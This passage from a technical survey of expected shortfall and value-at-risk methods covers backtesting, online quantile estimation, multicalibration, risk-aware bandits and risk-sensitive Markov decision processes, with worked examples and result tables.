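*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) covers the case where the bank reports only ES. Wang and Yu assume that VaR follows a GARCH-type model with unknown parameters. For every combination of parameters and tail quantile consistent with the ES reports, they compute the capital a supervisor would have if that combination were true, and use the smallest amount. This amount cannot exceed the capital for the true combination, so the error guarantee still holds. The guarantee fails if no combination describes the true VaR throughout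 the monitoring period, or if an ES report is too close to VaR.

The test is much weaker when VaR is unknown. Wang and Yu simulated 500 days in which the ES reports understated the tail by 10 per cent, and rejected when the capital reached 10. With normal shocks, the test detected the understatement in 28 per cent of samples, compared with 54 per cent when the same bets were made with the true parameters and VaR. With heavy-tailed shocks, the figures were 6 and 11 per cent.

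They also monitored ES forecasts for the NASDAQ index from 2005 to 2021. When the forecasts assumed normal shocks, their method, which ignores the VaR forecasts, took 363 trading days to reach a capital of 10, while three methods that use the VaR forecasts took between 480 and 714. The methods also placed their bets differently, so this difference doesn't show that ignoring VaR helps.

Coelho's procedure for comparing two forecasters uses the same betting idea and is also valid at any stopping time. In simulations it needed about two to three times as much data as the Diebold–Mariano test for the same chance of detecting a difference.

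### Forecasts from many predictors

Many newer ES models use dozens of predictors and rely on methods such as the lasso, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. The shrinkage leaves errors in the forecasts that may lead a calibration test to reject a correctly specified model. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, found in simulations that conventional tests can do this far too often. Evaluating the forecasts on new data doesn't by itself remove the problem.

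The test averages (L(v, y) − e)w, and their correction changes the test function w. If the true ES is a linear function of the predictors x and the estimated coefficients are off by d, the forecast e is off by x·d, which shifts the test's mean by −E[w x·d]. Du and colleagues replace w with the residual from a linear regression of w on x. This residual is uncorrelated with every predictor, so the shift disappears whatever d is. Small errors in VaR hardly matter either, because L is flat on average near the true VaR.

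The correction also prevents the test from detecting a wrong coefficient on a predictor already in the model, though the test can still detect an omitted predictor or a nonlinear effect.

Du and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of economic growth in the G7 countries, with 64 predictors available. In this setting, ES measures the average outcome in the worst quarters. For the United States, the test rejected a model based only on past growth when the test functions were certain financial variables, although the lasso had selected none of the additional predictors for the same forecast. This is possible because the lasso keeps a variable only if it improves the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas the test checks for any information in the variable that the model omits. For Canada, the correction changed some rejections to passes and vice versa, depending on the test function.

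## What can be learned from losses that arrive one at a time?

A forecaster who sees one loss a day can estimate VaR without storing past losses, by keeping one number and correcting it after each loss. The corrections keep the frequency of exceedances close to 1 − α even if the loss distribution changes. If the distribution is stable, the forecaster can also estimate ES by updating a second number alongside the first. Guarantees that hold for any sequence of losses are harder to get for ES, and some are impossible.

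### Tracking a quantile

The simplest online rule starts with an estimate v and a step size η. It raises v by ηα after a loss above v and lowers v by η(1 − α) after any other loss. With α = 0.95 and η = 1, v rises by 0.95 after a loss above v and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

This update rule is gradient descent on the pinball score. For an outcome y, the slope of the score at v is 1{y ≤ v} − α, which is −α after an exceedance and 1 − α otherwise, and the rule subtracts η times this slope. On average v therefore moves by η(α − F(v)) a round, so it rises when it is below VaR and falls when it is above. In the running example with η = 1, an estimate that starts at 0 rises by 0.05 a round on average and needs about 200 rounds to reach the VaR of 10, while one that starts at 50 falls by 0.01 a round on average and needs about 4,000. A larger η speeds this up but makes the estimate fluctuate more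 around VaR.

The rule also controls the frequency of exceedances. If N of the first T losses exceed the estimate, adding up the steps gives

v_{T+1} − v₁ = ηαN − η(1 − α)(T − N) = η(N − (1 − α)T),

and dividing by ηT gives

N/T − (1 − α) = (v_{T+1} − v₁)/(ηT).

Suppose that v₁ and all losses lie between 0 and B. The estimate rises only when a loss exceeds it, which requires the estimate to be below B, so it can never pass B + ηα. It falls only when a loss is at or below it, which requires the estimate to be at least 0, so it can never drop below −η(1 − α). The estimates v_{T+1} and v₁ therefore differ by at most B + η, and the exceedance frequency is within (B + η)/(ηT) of 1 − α.

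With B = 50, η = 1 and T = 10,000, the gap is at most 51/10,000, so between 4.49 and 5.51 per cent of losses exceed the estimate. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds for any order of losses, even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing the current estimate.

Over 250 days, the same bound is 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Raising η to 50 reduces it to 0.8 points but ruins the forecasts. Suppose every loss is zero. The estimate then falls from 45 to −2.5 in steps of 2.5. At −2.5, a loss of zero counts as an exceedance, and the estimate returns to 45. Exactly one loss in twenty exceeds the estimate, yet the forecasts are as uninformative as those of the random reporter in the previous section. So the bound does not imply that v is close to VaR on any particular day, or that exceedances are equally likely on calm and turbulent days. It also does not measure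 how large the losses beyond v are.

### When the estimate converges

With a fixed η the estimate never settles, because each exceedance moves it by ηα. If all losses come from one distribution, shrinking the steps over time lets it settle. Finding the zero of a function from noisy observations in this way is called stochastic approximation. Bardou, Frikha and Pagès (2008) apply it to VaR and ES in *Computing VaR and CVaR using Stochastic Approximation and Adaptive Unconstrained Importance Sampling*.

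The convergence theorem they use has two main conditions. The step sizes γₙ must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can reach VaR from any starting point, while their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Steps proportional to 1/n satisfy both requirements. The other condition is that the average update always points towards the target. For one number, this means that the expected identification function is negative below the true value and positive above it. (The theorem also needs this function to be continuous and the noise not to grow too fast, and Bardou and colleagues assume a continuous loss distribution.)

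The recursion only needs the slope of the expected score to change sign once, which order-sensitivity ensures, so the expected score doesn't have to be convex. The same recursion therefore works for expectiles and many other elicitable measures, with their own identification function in place of 1{y ≤ v} − α. If the slope changes sign more than once, the result can depend on the starting point. In the earlier example of a Lambda-quantile whose level rises from 0.95 to 0.98 at a loss of 30, a recursion with small steps ends at 10 if it starts at 20, and at 50 if it starts at 40.

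### Adding expected shortfall

Estimating ES again requires an estimate of VaR. After each loss y, the forecaster evaluates the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss L(v, y) = v + (y − v)⁺/(1 − α), where v is the VaR estimate from before y arrived. The ES estimate C is the running average of these values, so the n-th loss changes C by (L(v, y) − C)/n. For example, with α = 0.95, v = 10 and C = 42 after 999 losses, a loss of 50 raises C by 0.77 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.03. For smooth distributions, small errors in v have little effect on the ES estimate.

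VaR and ES can use different step sizes. The running average has a natural step of 1/n, but the best step for VaR depends on the density of losses at VaR, which is unknown. Bardou and colleagues avoid this problem by using larger steps, proportional to 1/nᵃ with a between ½ and 1, and then reporting the average of all the estimates so far. They prove that both averages converge, with errors that shrink like 1/√n and are approximately normal. The limiting variances are

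α(1 − α)/f(VaR)² for VaR and Var((Y − VaR)⁺)/(1 − α)² for ES,

where f is the density of the loss. The first is the same as for a quantile read off a sorted sample, and the second is what one would get by averaging L with VaR known in advance. For standard normal losses at α = 0.95, the standard errors after 10,000 losses are about 0.021 and 0.025.

These results allow both estimates to use the same step sizes. The paper uses this version because it varied less in the early rounds of the numerical examples than one with separate step sizes.

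The online method is no more accurate than sorting the sample, but it needs very little memory. Convergence is erratic in practice because most of the information comes from rare large losses. In the running example, even with v fixed at 10, the ES estimate has a standard error of 1.6 after 10,000 losses. Bardou and colleagues reduce the noise with importance sampling, which simulates large losses more often than they would occur and gives them correspondingly less weight. This helps a firm that simulates losses from a model of its portfolio, but not one that has to wait for real losses.

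### When the distribution changes

A running average gives a loss from ten years ago as much weight as yesterday's. Replacing 1/n with a fixed step β gives older losses less weight, with a memory of roughly 1/β rounds. With β = 0.004, a memory of about 250 days, and v held at 10, the ES estimate in the running example has a standard deviation of 7 around the true value of 42. With β = 0.001, the standard deviation falls to 3.5, but the estimate takes four times as long to adapt.

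Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose the amount of history anew each day by comparing scores:

1. For each candidate window, such as the last 250 or 500 days, find the forecast that minimises the average score over that window.
2. Test the forecast from a long window on each shorter, more recent window. It can't score better there than the forecast fitted to that window, so the question is how much worse it is.
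3. Reject the long window if the difference exceeds a threshold on any of the shorter ones.
4. Use the longest window that survives.

The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the days in the short window, refits the forecast to each, and records how much worse the refitted forecasts score on the original days. The threshold is the 90 per cent quantile of these differences, so a long window fails only if its forecast scores worse than sampling noise would usually explain.

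The procedure needs a strictly consistent score, so it can't forecast ES without VaR. When the sample is large and the distribution hasn't changed, a single comparison wrongly rejects a long window about 10 per cent of the time. The error rate of the whole procedure is unknown because it makes many overlapping comparisons. Li and colleagues prove that, when a mean jumps once and the score is squared error, the chance of keeping a window that reaches well past the jump tends to zero.

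In simulated VaR forecasts at α = 0.95, the method did best when the distribution changed abruptly. After one jump in the mean, its total excess score was 5.0, compared with 7.8 for a fixed 250-day window and 35.4 for all past data. When the mean followed a random walk, the 250-day window was slightly better, scoring 4.9 against the method's 5.4.

They also forecast VaR and ES for the S&P 500 from December 2006 to October 2025. The table gives average joint scores in per cent, and lower scores are better. The formula-based method, an earlier one by Huang and Wang, makes the same comparisons but sets its thresholds by formula.

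| Period | Bootstrap thresholds | Formula-based thresholds | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| COVID-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The bootstrap version performs best over the whole period but not in any of the three crises. It also has an advantage over the fixed windows because it selects its window with the same score used to rank the methods.

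### Regret against an adversary

If an opponent chooses the losses, there may be no true VaR to converge to. A common alternative is to bound regret, the forecaster's total score minus that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight.

For the pinball score, the online rule has small regret. Let gₜ be the slope of the score in round t, and let u be any fixed forecast between 0 and B. Since v_{t+1} = vₜ − ηgₜ,

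(v_{t+1} − u)² = (vₜ − u)² − 2ηgₜ(vₜ − u) + η²gₜ².

The score is convex, so the forecaster's score in round t exceeds that of u by at most gₜ(vₜ − u). Summing over all rounds gives

regret ≤ (v₁ − u)²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ gₜ².

With B = 50, η = 1 and T = 10,000, the first term is at most 1,250. The exceedance bound limits the second term to about 260, so the average regret is at most about 0.15 per round. If η shrinks like 1/√T, total regret grows only like √T and the average tends to zero.

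The same argument works for VaR and ES together. The joint score with h(e) = 1/e is convex in 1/ES and VaR/ES, so gradient steps in these two numbers keep regret small, provided losses are bounded and ES forecasts stay between two positive limits.

Regret works well here because a total score is a sum, so later rounds cannot change what an earlier round contributed. This no longer holds if the goal is a low ES over the learner's whole sequence of losses. Suppose a learner divides money between two funds. In the first half of the sequence, fund A loses 1 every round, while fund B loses 2 in a random 2.5 per cent of rounds and 0 otherwise. In the second half, one fund continues as before and the other loses 100 every round. Whichever fund continues as before has an ES of 1 over the whole sequence.

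Let p be the share that the learner holds in A during the first half. Even if the learner then moves entirely to the right fund, the ES of the learner's losses is 1 + 0.25(1 − p) if A carries on and 1 + 0.25p if B does. One of these is at least 1.125, so the learner can end up 0.125 or more above the best fund, however long the sequence is. Varying the share from round to round doesn't help. Switching funds pools the pair of losses that earlier showed ES has no consistent score.

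Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman proved in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (2006) that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret for two other measures of a whole sequence, the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) and a combination of mean and variance. They did find a no-regret algorithm for a "localized" version of the mean-variance measure. On six years of S&P 500 data, they report that it beat traditional online algorithms on both measures and on accumulated wealth.

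The problem can also arise without an opponent. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of several options each round and sees only the outcome of that option. Each option has a fixed but unknown distribution. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2018), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, show that regret in mean and variance over T rounds can grow as slowly as log T for any given set of distributions. In the worst case, however, it grows in proportion to T, compared with √T when only the mean matters. The extra regret arises because switching between options with different means adds variance to the outcomes.

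Changing the setting or the benchmark can restore useful guarantees. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) gives regret bounds for the Sharpe ratio in bandit problems. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) studies randomised algorithms that aim to minimise the ES of their cost relative to the best cost in hindsight.

### Calibration for every forecast value and group

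The rule with η = 50 has the right exceedance frequency overall, but all its exceedances happen when the forecast is −2.5. Calibration rules this out by requiring the right frequency among the rounds that share a forecast value. For other risk measures, calibration requires that the risk measure of the pooled outcomes from all rounds with forecast x equal x. Multicalibration requires the same within each of many overlapping groups, such as days with high volatility or loans in one region.

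In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) ask which measures this requirement makes sense for. A forecaster who knows the truth should pass, but may not with ES. If each of the two losses in that earlier pair applies on half of all days, the true ES is 1 every day, but the pooled losses have an ES of 1.25. Noarov and Roth prove that the true forecasts are always calibrated if and only if the measure is elicitable, under the same continuity and no-flat-spots conditions that Steinwart and colleagues used. This is because calibration pools distributions with equal values of the measure, so the measure needs convex level sets.

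For elicitable measures, Noarov and Roth give an algorithm that corrects existing forecasts. It looks for a group and a forecast value where the average of the identification function is far from zero, and shifts the forecasts there. Every correction lowers the expected score, so the process must end.

They also give an online version for losses chosen by an adversary. If the adversary had to reveal each day's loss distribution first, the forecaster could simply report the true value. A minimax argument then shows that a forecaster who moves first can do almost as well by choosing at random among m possible forecasts. For a collection 𝒢 of groups, the expected calibration error is at most

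2CL/m + 2C² log(T)/T + 12C²√(ln(|𝒢|m)/T),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups, C bounds the size of the identification function, and L limits how fast its expected value changes with the forecast. For VaR, L is a limit on the density of losses, so the adversary can't concentrate the probability at one point. The simple exceedance bound needs no such restriction.

The bound is weak for tail risks because the error is an average of squared deviations. For 95% VaR with losses between 0 and 1, 100 groups, 100 possible forecasts and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.05 even when L = 1, its smallest possible value. A forecaster who always reports the largest possible loss has an error of 0.05² = 0.0025, well below the bound.

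*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) gives an algorithm whose total error over T rounds grows roughly like T^(1/3), compared with √T for Noarov and Roth. After a million rounds, the average error is of order 0.0001 rather than 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient if it has access to a suitable online learning method. The paper also replaces groups with more general functions of the data.

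ES can be multicalibrated together with VaR. Noarov and Roth's algorithm alternates between correcting the VaR forecasts among cases with the same ES forecast and correcting the ES forecasts among cases with the same VaR forecast. Its guarantee assumes a fixed data distribution, so it does not cover losses chosen by an adversary.

### Choosing actions by their risk

A bandit learner can also compare actions by the risk of each one's outcome. Regret is then the difference between the chosen action's risk and the lowest available risk, summed over rounds, which avoids the problem with risk measures of a whole sequence. If a few actions repeat and their distributions stay fixed, the learner can estimate each action's ES from the losses observed for that action. Elicitability becomes useful when actions differ from round to round and the learner has to generalise from their features.

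*Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss* (Saux and Maillard, 2022) studies this case. It assumes the risk measure is a linear function of an action's features, with unknown coefficients. Each round, the algorithm fits the coefficients by minimising the total score on past outcomes plus a small penalty on large coefficients. It then picks the action with the best estimate after an allowance for uncertainty, so that it also tries actions with little data.

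The main assumption is that the score's curvature in the forecast lies between two positive numbers, m and M. The features and coefficients must also be bounded, and the slopes of the score must have light tails. With high probability, regret over T rounds is then of order

(M/m)(σd/√m)√T log T,

where d is the number of features and σ measures the noise.

For the mean, with half the squared error as the score, m and M are both 1. For the 0.95-expectile they are 0.1 and 1.9, which makes the bound about 60 times as large as for the mean, given the same σ and d. A modified allowance for uncertainty reduces that ratio to about 14. These are worst-case bounds, but they fit the intuition that learning about rare outcomes takes more data.

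The pinball score has no curvature away from its kink, so the theory does not cover VaR, even though VaR is elicitable and its score is convex. Saux and Maillard leave ES for later work because it would require fitting two numbers at once.

In one experiment, the learner chose between two actions by the 0.90-expectile of the loss, and the action with the better mean was often the wrong choice. A standard algorithm for means kept making the same mistake, so its regret grew in proportion to time, while regret under the new algorithm grew more slowly. The new algorithm refits its coefficients every round, so a run of 1,500 rounds took 815 seconds, compared with 37 for the standard algorithm. Replacing the full refit with occasional gradient steps cut this to 60 seconds but slightly increased regret.

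## How can an agent minimise the risk of its total cost?

In many problems, unlike in bandit problems, the choice in one round affects the options in the next. For example, a trader's purchase today changes what the trader can sell tomorrow. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The probabilities of the cost and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy gives the total cost Y a probability distribution, and the agent looks for the policy under which Y has the lowest risk.

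When the risk measure is the mean, dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected total cost by working backwards. It finds the best action for every state in the last step, then the best action in the step before, given how the agent will act afterwards, and so on. Past costs add the same amount to the expected total whatever the agent does next, so the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. With ES, the best action can also depend on past costs.

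### Why the best plan can change halfway

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example. In terms of costs, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can accept a sure cost of 1 or take a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.75 and 1.5 with probability 0.25. The agent aims to minimise the ES of its total cost at level 0.75, which is the average of the worst quarter of totals.

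| When the agent gambles | Possible totals, with probabilities | ES at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 (0.5), 2 (0.5) | 2 |
| Always | 0 (0.375), 1 (0.375), 1.5 (0.125), 2.5 (0.125) | 2 |
| Only after a first cost of 0 | 0 (0.375), 1.5 (0.125), 2 (0.5) | 2 |
| Only after a first cost of 1 | 1 (0.875), 2.5 (0.125) | 1.75 |

The best policy depends on the first cost, even though that cost does not affect what can happen in the second step. If the agent accepts the certain cost after a high first cost, half of all totals are 2, so every total in the worst quarter is 2. If it gambles instead, most of those totals become 1.

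Suppose the first cost was 1 and the agent recalculates. The ES of the remaining cost is 1.5 for the gamble and 1 for the certain cost, so the agent abandons the plan and takes the certain cost. It would also take the certain cost after a first cost of 0. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore never gambles, and the ES of its total cost, calculated at the start, is 2. The best plan today may no longer be the best plan tomorrow, a problem known as time inconsistency.

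An agent that minimises the entropic risk of its total cost Y can ignore past costs when choosing an action. The expected value of exp(γY) is the product of a factor for the costs already incurred and a factor for the remaining costs, and the action affects only the second factor.

### Fixing the auxiliary variable first

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed in 2011 how to restore dynamic programming for ES. Their method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

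1. Write the ES of the total cost as the minimum over v of v + E[(Y − v)⁺]/(1 − α).
2. Swap the two minimisations. The agent wants the lowest value over all pairs of a policy and a v, so it can search over policies first and over v afterwards.
3. Fix v. The policy now affects only E[(Y − v)⁺], which is an ordinary expected value.
4. Add a number r to the state. It starts at v and falls by each cost the agent pays, so it shows how much more the agent can pay before the total exceeds v. There is then no cost until the end, when the agent pays the amount by which r is below zero.
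5. Solve this problem by working backwards, and repeat for other values of v to find the best one.

If W_t(s, r) is the lowest expected final payment from state s with threshold r at time t, the recursion is

W_T(s, r) = (−r)⁺ and W_t(s, r) = min over actions of E[W_{t+1}(s′, r − c)],

where c is the cost of the step and s′ the next state.

In the two-step example, the best v is 1. After a first cost of 1, r is 0, and the expected excess is 0.375 for the gamble and 1 for the certain cost, so the agent gambles. After a first cost of 0, r is 1, and the expected excess is 0.125 for the gamble and 0 for the certain cost, so the agent chooses the certain cost. The average excess is 0.1875, so the ES is 1 + 0.1875/0.25 = 1.75, the lowest in the table.

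An agent that keeps track of r has no reason to abandon the plan, because the rest of the plan is still optimal for the current threshold. Bäuerle and Ott describe this as a time-consistent interpretation of ES, in which the decision-maker commits to v instead of α. The commitment can lead to odd behaviour. Once r has fallen to zero, every further unit of cost counts in full, so the agent minimises the expected remaining cost as if it had no aversion to risk. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, point out that controlling only the risk of the total may let an agent visit high-risk states. They instead study applying the risk measure at every step.

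If the cost of each later step is multiplied by a further discount factor β, the new threshold is (r − c)/β. For β below 1, Bäuerle and Ott extend the method to infinitely many steps. They also prove that an optimal policy exists if costs are bounded, the sets of available actions are compact and the transition probabilities satisfy a continuity condition.

A gambling example illustrates the method. The gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, each with a 0.8 chance of winning the stake. The table shows the average final capital in the worst 1 − α share of 100,000 simulations, so higher numbers are better. Each row is the optimal policy for one level.

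| Policy optimal for | α = 0.123 | α = 0.492 | α = 0.8145 | α = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.123 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.492 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.8145 | 8.47 | 8.09 | 6.50 | 0.08 |
| α = 0.975 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The first policy stakes everything in every game and ends with either 160 or nothing, while the last never bets. Each policy is the best of the four at its own level but can do very badly further out in the tail.

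### Other risk measures and neural networks

Han and colleagues extend the method to all measures of their form inf over v of h(E[f(Y, v)], v). Besides optimised certainty equivalents and entropic value at risk, these include variance, the mean absolute deviation, the variantile, and the mean plus a multiple of any of these or of ES. Because h increases in its first argument, the best policy for a fixed v is the one that minimises E[f(Y, v)].

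For ES, the total and v matter only through their difference, so a single threshold r can represent both. That is not true of every f, so Han and colleagues keep v separate and add the accumulated cost y to the state. For a fixed v the recursion is

V_T(s, y) = f(y, v) and V_t(s, y) = min over actions of E[V_{t+1}(s′, y + c)].

They assume that the sets of states and actions are compact, costs are bounded, and f and h are continuous. They also need a bounded interval that contains a best v. For entropic value at risk such an interval may not exist, but one can find a bounded interval that comes as close to the minimum as desired. Unlike most earlier researchers, they do not assume that costs and transition probabilities change continuously with states and actions. An optimal policy may therefore not exist, but they prove that the recursion still gives the lowest attainable value and that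 some sequence of policies approaches it.

In practice the transition probabilities are unknown and there are too many states for a table, so they train two neural networks on simulated episodes. Both networks take the time, the state, the accumulated cost and v as inputs. The algorithm has three parts:

- **Critic.** The first network predicts the expected value of f(Y, v) under the current policy. Training moves each prediction towards the network's own prediction one step later, or towards f itself in the last step.
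- **Actor.** The second network is the policy. Training makes actions more likely when the critic predicts a low final cost after them.
- **Search for v.** Gradient descent looks for the v with the lowest h(predicted cost at the start, v).

Each training episode also needs a value of v, which Han and colleagues draw from a normal distribution around the current best value, reducing the spread over time. Drawing v uniformly from the whole interval would also work, but much of the training would then use values far from the best one. For ES, they estimate the best v with the α-quantile of the simulated total costs instead of a gradient search, since the best v for a given policy is its VaR.

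For any fixed policy, there is provably a critic network that is accurate for all times, accumulated costs and values of v, except on an arbitrarily small set of states. If the critic is accurate enough and the policy is nearly optimal for every v, the v with the lowest predicted risk is close to a true minimiser. These results do not show that training will find such a critic or policy, or that gradient descent will find the v with the lowest predicted risk.

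The experiment is a simulated trading problem with five periods. The price fluctuates around 1 and tends to return to it. The trader starts with a random inventory between −5 and 5, trades up to 2 units a period, and pays a small transaction cost and a penalty for any inventory left at the end. Costs are negative profits. One baseline minimises the mean cost, and another, by Coache and Jaimungal, applies ES at every step. The results come from 300,000 new simulations per policy:

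| Trained to minimise | Mean | ES at 0.8 | ES at 0.6 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.524 | 0.253 | 0.086 | 0.523 |
| ES at 0.8 | −0.261 | 0.215 | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| ES at 0.6 | −0.395 | 0.225 | 0.079 | 0.301 |
| ES at 0.8 at every step | −0.256 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.335 |
| ES at 0.6 at every step | −0.422 | 0.224 | 0.101 | 0.463 |
| Variance | 0.094 | 0.331 | 0.232 | 0.030 |
| Mean plus variance | −0.272 | 0.246 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

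Each policy does best on the measure it was trained for. Training on ES at 0.8 lowers that measure by 15 per cent compared with training on the mean, but halves the average profit. At 0.6 the improvement is small, and the policy trained on mean plus variance comes within 0.002 of the best result. Han and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so a gap that small may be noise. Both levels are also far less extreme than the 0.95 or 0.975 common in finance. At those higher levels, fewer simulated episodes would provide information about the tail.

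The policy trained on ES at 0.8 uses the accumulated cost much like the agent in the two-step example. At the same low price and the same inventory, it buys when profits so far are low and tends to hold its position when they are high.

### False valleys in the search over v

For a single policy, the Rockafellar–Uryasev objective is convex in v. The outer search, however, uses the lowest of these curves at each v, and the lower of two convex curves need not be convex. Suppose that the agent can choose between policy A, which costs 45 for certain, and policy B, whose total cost has the distribution of the running example. At α = 0.95 their objectives are:

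| v | Policy A | Policy B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 | 710 | 42 | 42 |
| 30 | 330 | 46 | 46 |
| 44 | 64 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 45 | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The lower curve reaches its minimum of 42 at v = 10, rises to about 49 just before v = 45, and drops to a second local minimum of 45 at v = 45. An agent that starts at v = 45 and alternates between choosing the best policy for v and the best v for that policy will stay there, because policy A is the better policy at v = 45 and 45 is the best v for policy A.

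The sampling method for ES also gets stuck. Suppose training draws v from a normal distribution with mean 45 and standard deviation 10, and finds the best policy for each v. Policy A is then best in about a fifth of the episodes, which is enough to keep the 95 per cent quantile of all simulated totals at 45.

Han and colleagues prove that alternating always makes the objective converge, but that it reaches the global minimum only under two further conditions. Write G_π(v) for the objective of policy π. There must be a non-negative function δ(v′, v) such that:

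- moving from the best v for any policy π to another value v′ raises G_π by at least δ(v′, v);
- at v′, the policy that is best for v is worse than any other policy by at most δ(v′, v).

With v = 45 and v′ = 10, the first condition applied to policy A requires δ to be at most 710 − 45 = 665. The second requires it to be at least 710 − 42 = 668. No δ satisfies both, and the gap of 3 equals the difference between the two valleys. When both conditions hold, any pair at which the alternation stops is a global minimum. The conditions therefore rule out false valleys by assumption, and checking them may be as hard as finding the best v. For ES, Han and colleagues give a version that also requires the distribution function of the total cost to keep rising on both sides of VaR. This requirement fails whenever the possible totals have gaps, as in policy B.

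False valleys also occur in less artificial problems. In the two-step example, the lower curve has a second valley at v = 2, where never gambling is optimal. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on that problem. After about 2,000 training steps, the networks first settled on a policy that ignored the first cost, and they found the best policy only after about 8,000. The training method draws v uniformly from all possible totals, so it keeps training on values outside the false valley. Bäuerle and Ott report that the curves in their casino problem are not convex in general. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, Xia and Glynn (2022) found several local minima in a related problem, where the agent minimises the ES of the cost of a single step in the long run. Their fast algorithm, which resets v to the current policy's VaR, is guaranteed to reach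 a local minimum, but not the global one.

A global search is still possible. Xia and Glynn note that the best v is the VaR of some policy, so it must be one of the possible total costs. In the example with policies A and B, the candidates are 0, 10, 45 and 50, and the best v is the one with the lowest objective value. If there are too many possible totals to try, one can search an evenly spaced grid instead. Raising v by some amount never raises the ES objective by more than that amount, so a grid with spacing 0.1 always comes within 0.1 of the minimum. For ES without discounting, a single backward recursion over r covers every starting threshold on such a grid, provided costs are multiples of the spacing.

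*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) narrows the search over v when the objective combines the mean and the variance. With v fixed, the algorithm minimises the true objective plus a multiple of (mean − v)². If the best policy for that v has a mean that differs from v by d, then no policy whose mean lies within d of v can have a lower true objective. The algorithm discards that range and tries a v outside it, and it reaches the global minimum after finitely many rounds.

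### Why value at risk needs a different method

An agent can minimise a risk measure by minimising an expected score over both the policy and v only if the measure is the minimum value of that score. VaR is the v that gives the minimum, so this joint search can choose the wrong policy. It favours policies with a predictable total cost, even a high one. It would choose policy A, whose expected pinball score is 0 at v = 45, over policy B, whose lowest expected score is 1.97, although A has a VaR of 45 and B has a VaR of only 10.

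No other choice of f and h solves this if h is continuous. In the earlier example of a loss of 100 with probability p, the 95% VaR jumps from 0 to 100 as p rises past 0.05. At p = 0.05, some v would have to bring the objective close to 0. By continuity, the same v would keep the objective close to 0 for slightly larger p, where the VaR is 100.

Minimising ES instead of VaR may lead to the wrong policy. Bäuerle and Ott compare a certain cost of 0.5 with a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. At level 0.5, the certain cost has the lower ES (0.5 against 2), but the gamble has the lower VaR (0 against 0.5).

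Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, minimise VaR by maximising the probability that the total cost stays at or below a target. This works because a policy's VaR is below a given total exactly when its probability of staying at or below the next lower possible total is at least α. For a fixed target, maximising that probability is an ordinary Markov decision problem once the state includes the amount left before the target. Their algorithm starts with any policy, computes its VaR, and finds the policy most likely to stay at or below the next lower total. If that probability is at least α, the new policy has a lower VaR and the algorithm repeats with it. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

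The agent starts from policy A, which has a VaR of 45, and the next lower total is 10. Policy B stays at or below 10 with probability 0.96, so the agent switches to it. The next target is 0, which B meets with probability 0.90 and A never meets, so the search ends at the global minimum of 10. The search can't stop at a local optimum, because the highest attainable probability of meeting a target never falls as the target rises. Earlier methods for VaR include a recursion over probability levels by Li and others in 2022, and policy-gradient methods that Xia and Pan say suffer from local optima.

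Expectiles with τ of at least one half fit the class defined by Han and colleagues, although their paper says that the class excludes expectiles as well as VaR. For τ = 0.95, let f(y, v) = 0.95(y − v)⁺ − 0.05(v − y)⁺, and let h(x, v) be v + 20x for positive x and v + x otherwise. The objective is then lowest at the expectile, where the expected value of f is zero. In the running example, the objective is 31.4 at v = 10, 22.4 at the expectile and 47.6 at v = 50. Bisection on v is a simpler outer search, because the lowest expected value of f that any policy attains falls as v rises and reaches zero at the lowest attainable expectile of the total cost.

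### How fast can an agent learn?

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them over repeated episodes. As in the bandit problems, its regret over K episodes is the sum of the gaps between the ES of each policy it used and the lowest attainable ES.

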